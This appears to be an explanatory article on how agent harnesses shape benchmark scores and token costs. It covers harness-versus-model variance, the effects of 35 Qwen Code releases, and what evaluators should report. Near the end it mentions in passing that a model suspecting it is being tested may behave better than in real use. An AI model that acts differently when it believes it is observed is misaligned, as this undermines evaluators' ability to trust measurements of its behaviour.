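Harnesses seem to differ more reliably in cost than in accuracy, though the size of the cost difference depends on the model. In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest for Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks. For GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much, with no clear gain in tasks solved.

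Part of the difference comes from the text a harness sends with every call. Claude Code's instructions and tool definitions take up about 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. But mini-SWE-agent doesn't condense its history, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it made 141 calls per task, compared with Claude Code's 104, so it ended up using the most tokens.

Vats and Golev report a much larger gap. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, 1.15 million against 28,000 with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Goose's figure is hard to believe. Goose solved 48% of the tasks, so 28,000 tokens per solved task is about 13,500 per attempt. With an average of 18 turns per attempt, that is 750 tokens a turn, less than the instructions and tool definitions alone in mini-SWE-agent. Goose's count probably leaves out much of the text that the harness resends with each model call. Vats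 and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible factor but still describe the gap as robust. OpenCode and OpenHands, whose totals they calculated in the same way, differ by less than a factor of two.

An early version of Arjmandi's study overstated the cost of the neutral harness by roughly five to eight times because it treated all developer kits' token counts alike. Some kits include reused input in their main token count, and others list it separately. In the corrected figures, the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus 4.8 and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The Opus ranking is still uncertain because 58 runs on the Anthropic account ended without a record of their usage.

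### Dividing the variance

A variance decomposition divides the differences between scores into parts attributed to the model, the harness, their interaction and rerun noise. Suppose two models each run twice in each of two harnesses. The scores below are invented percentages of tasks solved.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 58, 62 | 68, 72 | 65 |
| **Model B** | 48, 52 | 50, 54 | 51 |
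| **Average** | 55 | 61 | 58 |

Wang and colleagues use this formula in their study of medical agents:

$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}$$

Here $y_{mhr}$ is the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $r$, and $\mu$ is the overall average, 58. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is +7 for model A, because its average is 65, and −7 for model B. The harness effect $\beta_h$ is −3 for harness 1 and +3 for harness 2. For model A in harness 2, the overall average and these two effects add up to 68, but the model's average there is 70, so the interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is +2. The rerun component $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is the difference between a run's score and the average for that model and harness. It is −2 for model A's first run in harness 2, which scored 58 + 7 + 3 + 2 − 2 = 68.

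In this example, each component has the same size in every cell, so squaring it gives its variance. The last column of the next table shows what happens if model B scores 12 points higher in every run.

| Component | Size | Variance | Share of total | Share with a stronger model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 7 | 49 | 74% | 6% |
| Harness | 3 | 9 | 14% | 50% |
| Interaction | 2 | 4 | 6% | 22% |
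| Rerun | 2 | 4 | 6% | 22% |

Harness 2 scores 6 points higher on average in both cases, but the harness's share of the variance rises from 14% to 50% only because the two models' scores are closer together. This share depends on which models and harnesses a study includes, so two studies can report very different shares without contradicting each other.

The real figures vary just as widely. Wang and colleagues tested five open models in five harnesses, running each combination three times on 107 medical tasks, for a total of 8,025 attempts. Their figure of about a quarter covers the harness and its interaction with the model together. With the model Gemma 4 26B, for example, agents correctly answered 49% of questions about long patient histories in ZeroClaw and 77% in Codex. Harnesses usually differed more in how often agents gave any answer than in how accurate agents were on the questions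 answered in every harness.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public leaderboards, which are poorly suited to separating a model's effect from its harness's. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses appear with only one model. When a model and a harness appear only together, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the score. Bulut therefore concentrated on 35 runs in which ten models and ten harnesses overlap. Bulut also converted the scores to an ability scale that accounts for task difficulty.

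The table includes shares we calculated from Zhang, Xu and colleagues' nine average scores. It combines interaction and rerun noise for their study and Bulut's, because neither analysis separates the two.

| Study | Model | Harness | Interaction, including rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 14% | 5% |
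| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues write that it would count against their claim if this kind of analysis consistently found smaller harness variance. Bulut found this on both benchmarks. But the SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026 and include models of very different strength, which the claim excludes. So few of the runs overlap that the harness's true share of the variance on SWE-bench could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

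These percentages don't isolate the effect of information, because everything in the harness changed at once. A high harness share could come entirely from better tools, and a low one could occur because distracting instructions cancelled out the benefit of a useful status line. Claude Code, with 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, did no better on average than mini-SWE-agent, with 800. The two harnesses also differ in their tools and in how they handle history, so this result doesn't show that long instructions achieve little. Agents with equal scores may also have held different beliefs while they worked.

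### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models explains a good part of the dispute, as in the invented example. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested models so similar that rerun noise may account for most of the difference between them. Liu and Han found that reruns changed the outcome of between 6% and 13% of tasks. At that rate, three equally good models, each with two runs of 100 tasks, would show a variance of about 1 to 2 squared percentage points by chance. The measured variance was 2.4 across models and 18.5 across harnesses. The harness effect is therefore real, but the ratio of 7.8 comes from dividing by a model variance that could be mostly noise.

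The effect of changing the harness also depends on which harnesses are compared. Repairing a serious fault can raise scores greatly, while refining a harness that already works may add little. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A difference that large reflects whether a harness works properly with the benchmark more than which design is better.

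That can't be the whole explanation, because mini-SWE-agent is also very basic and performed about as well as Claude Code. Step limits may have contributed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues stopped every run after 50 steps, whereas mini-SWE-agent sometimes averaged 141 on the hard tasks. An agent can recover from wasted steps if it has plenty left, but under a tight limit each one makes failure more likely. Rerunning the nine combinations with a higher limit would test this.

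Tasks also differ in how much they depend on the harness's memory. An agent playing an ARC-AGI-3 game has what it has learned about the rules only in its context, whereas an agent repairing software can reread the code and tests on disk if it loses track. This would explain why discarding an agent's reasoning hurt performance so much in the games, while very different ways of handling history made little difference on average in coding. This explanation is still a guess, because no one has run the same pair of harnesses on both kinds of task.

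Stronger models don't consistently depend less on their harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in every harness, and OpenCode's worst result came with a much weaker model. But GPT-6 Astra, which was among the strongest models available, had the largest gap between harnesses.

Many of the large differences in the literature come from single runs. Liu and Han calculate that an experimenter using 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Detecting a 5-point difference 80% of the time takes about 445 tasks. Many advertised improvements are smaller than 5 points. One company claims that its harness beats Claude Code by 2.4 points, but the scores from ten reruns of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points.

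### Thirty-five releases of one harness

An update changes an agent's harness, and the user may not notice. Qwen Code, Alibaba's command-line coding agent, averaged ten releases a week, and many such agents update themselves. Users often complain that an agent has become worse after an update, and they usually blame the model.

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of harness updates while keeping the model fixed. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with Qwen3-Next-80B, each twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

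The success rate ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend over time. One of the earliest releases had the best score. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The initial instructions and tool definitions had grown by about 8%, and the agent made 18% more model calls, each of which sent the whole conversation again.

The 16-point range overstates how much quality changed. Two runs of the same release gave different results on about 12% of tasks, and at that rate the scores of 35 identical releases would span roughly 10 points by chance alone. Some of the differences between releases are probably real. The researchers also left out one release in which a bug had severely restricted the agent's tools, so the range doesn't include the worst effects an update can have.

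They looked through the code changes for likely causes. The table gives four of their examples.

| Update | Notable changes | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1.1 to 0.1.2 | Repaired the feature that condenses long conversations | About the same | 231,000 → 170,000 |
| 0.1.4 to 0.1.5 | Rewrote the search tools and changed how their output reaches the model | 26% → 26% | 217,000 → 330,000 |
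| 0.2.3 to 0.3.0 | Rebuilt the input and output layer and added language settings to the system prompt | 26% → 33% | 259,000 → 600,000 |
| 0.5.0 to 0.5.1 | Changed the default sampling settings and the format of tool definitions | 27% → 34% | 561,000 → 642,000 |

The changes in token use are large, and the explanations for them are plausible. When the condensing feature was broken, old material piled up in the context, and fixing the feature cut token use by about a quarter. But each release contained several changes, and the researchers didn't test them separately. The two 7-point gains are even less certain. With two runs of 50 tasks, one or two of the 34 updates would show a change that large by chance, so the updates may not have caused either gain.

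Developers had tests for all of this code, and every change in these examples passed them. Such tests check whether a search tool returns the right lines, so they miss a change that makes the agent use 50% more tokens to do the same work.

The researchers also divided the harness into ten components and looked for those where changes tended to coincide with worse results. They considered context management, which determines what information the model receives, one of the two riskiest. Releases that mainly added code to this component tended to use tokens less efficiently, but the correlation was modest (−0.35) and was one of many they tested.

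In OpenAI's account, retaining reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. An update that accidentally disabled both could therefore cut performance on similar tasks by two-thirds, even if the model and the written instructions stayed the same.

### What evaluators should disclose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every benchmark result come with a "Harness Card". The card would describe the agent's tools, where it runs and within what limits, how the harness builds the context, when the harness retries, what it records, how it checks results, and what requires human approval. The researchers also recommend testing at least two models in two clearly different harnesses before claiming that a model or a harness caused an improvement.

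A written description of a harness may still omit the most important detail. In the purchasing project, a checklist of finished steps worked in the user's message but did nothing in the system prompt, so "The harness displays a checklist of finished steps" would leave out the location that made the difference. Evaluators could avoid this problem by publishing everything the model received on a sample task, call by call. This is possible even when the harness is closed. Wang and colleagues recorded every request by placing a program between each harness and the model.

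The evidence supports reporting these items along with the score:

| What to report | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact harness version and all limits on steps, time and response length | OpenCode lost attempts because of a response limit |
| What the harness keeps of the agent's history and reasoning | GPT-6 Astra gained 36 points at maximum effort |
| A rerun with nothing changed | Reruns changed as many outcomes on hard tasks as a new harness did |
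| Results for more than one model | OpenCode was worst with one model and best with another |
| Cost, with an explanation of how it counts reused input | A counting error overstated one harness's cost at least fivefold |
| How each run ended | In Arjmandi's study, 22 of 81 runs that hit the time limit had already produced a correct repair |

ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its harnesses and labels them. A common harness allows a direct comparison of models, while each company's own settings show what a customer could achieve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet of ARC Prize accepts that different settings create a "potential parity issue" but considers them fine if the settings and the cost are clear. That seems right for customers, who buy the model and harness together, but it is less satisfactory for anyone tracking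 models' progress, because a rising score could come from either one.

### What to retest after an update

A deployer should first check that only the harness has changed. Arjmandi's software confirmed the model's identity before every batch of runs, because a provider can switch versions without the user noticing. The deployer should then run the old release again alongside the new one, preferably twice, because an old score from a different day provides no estimate of how much scores vary between reruns.

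Few companies can run hundreds of test tasks for every update, and a test with 50 tasks will usually miss a moderate fall in the success rate. Other measures reveal problems sooner. Tokens per task, the number of model calls, the share of runs that end without an answer, and the number of responses cut off at a limit can change a great deal while the success rate barely moves. The 52% rise in token use in Qwen Code 0.1.5 was obvious with only 50 tasks.

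It is also worth comparing the exact text that the old and new releases send to the model for the same task. A shorter error message or a relocated status line may look harmless in the release notes, but small changes of this kind had large effects in the earlier experiments. If the comparison shows such a change, the deployer can test the behaviour it is most likely to affect:

- If the history or its summaries have changed, does the agent repeat finished work or lose track of what it has learned?
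- If error messages or refusals have changed, does it retry when it should, and stop when it should?
- If a budget or token count has appeared, moved or disappeared, does it finish too early or run over?
- If the instructions have grown, does it still produce output in the required format?

These tests should look as much like real work as possible, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. They are also worth repeating when only the model changes, because the same unusable advice in an error message did far more harm to GPT-6 Astra than to GPT-5.5.
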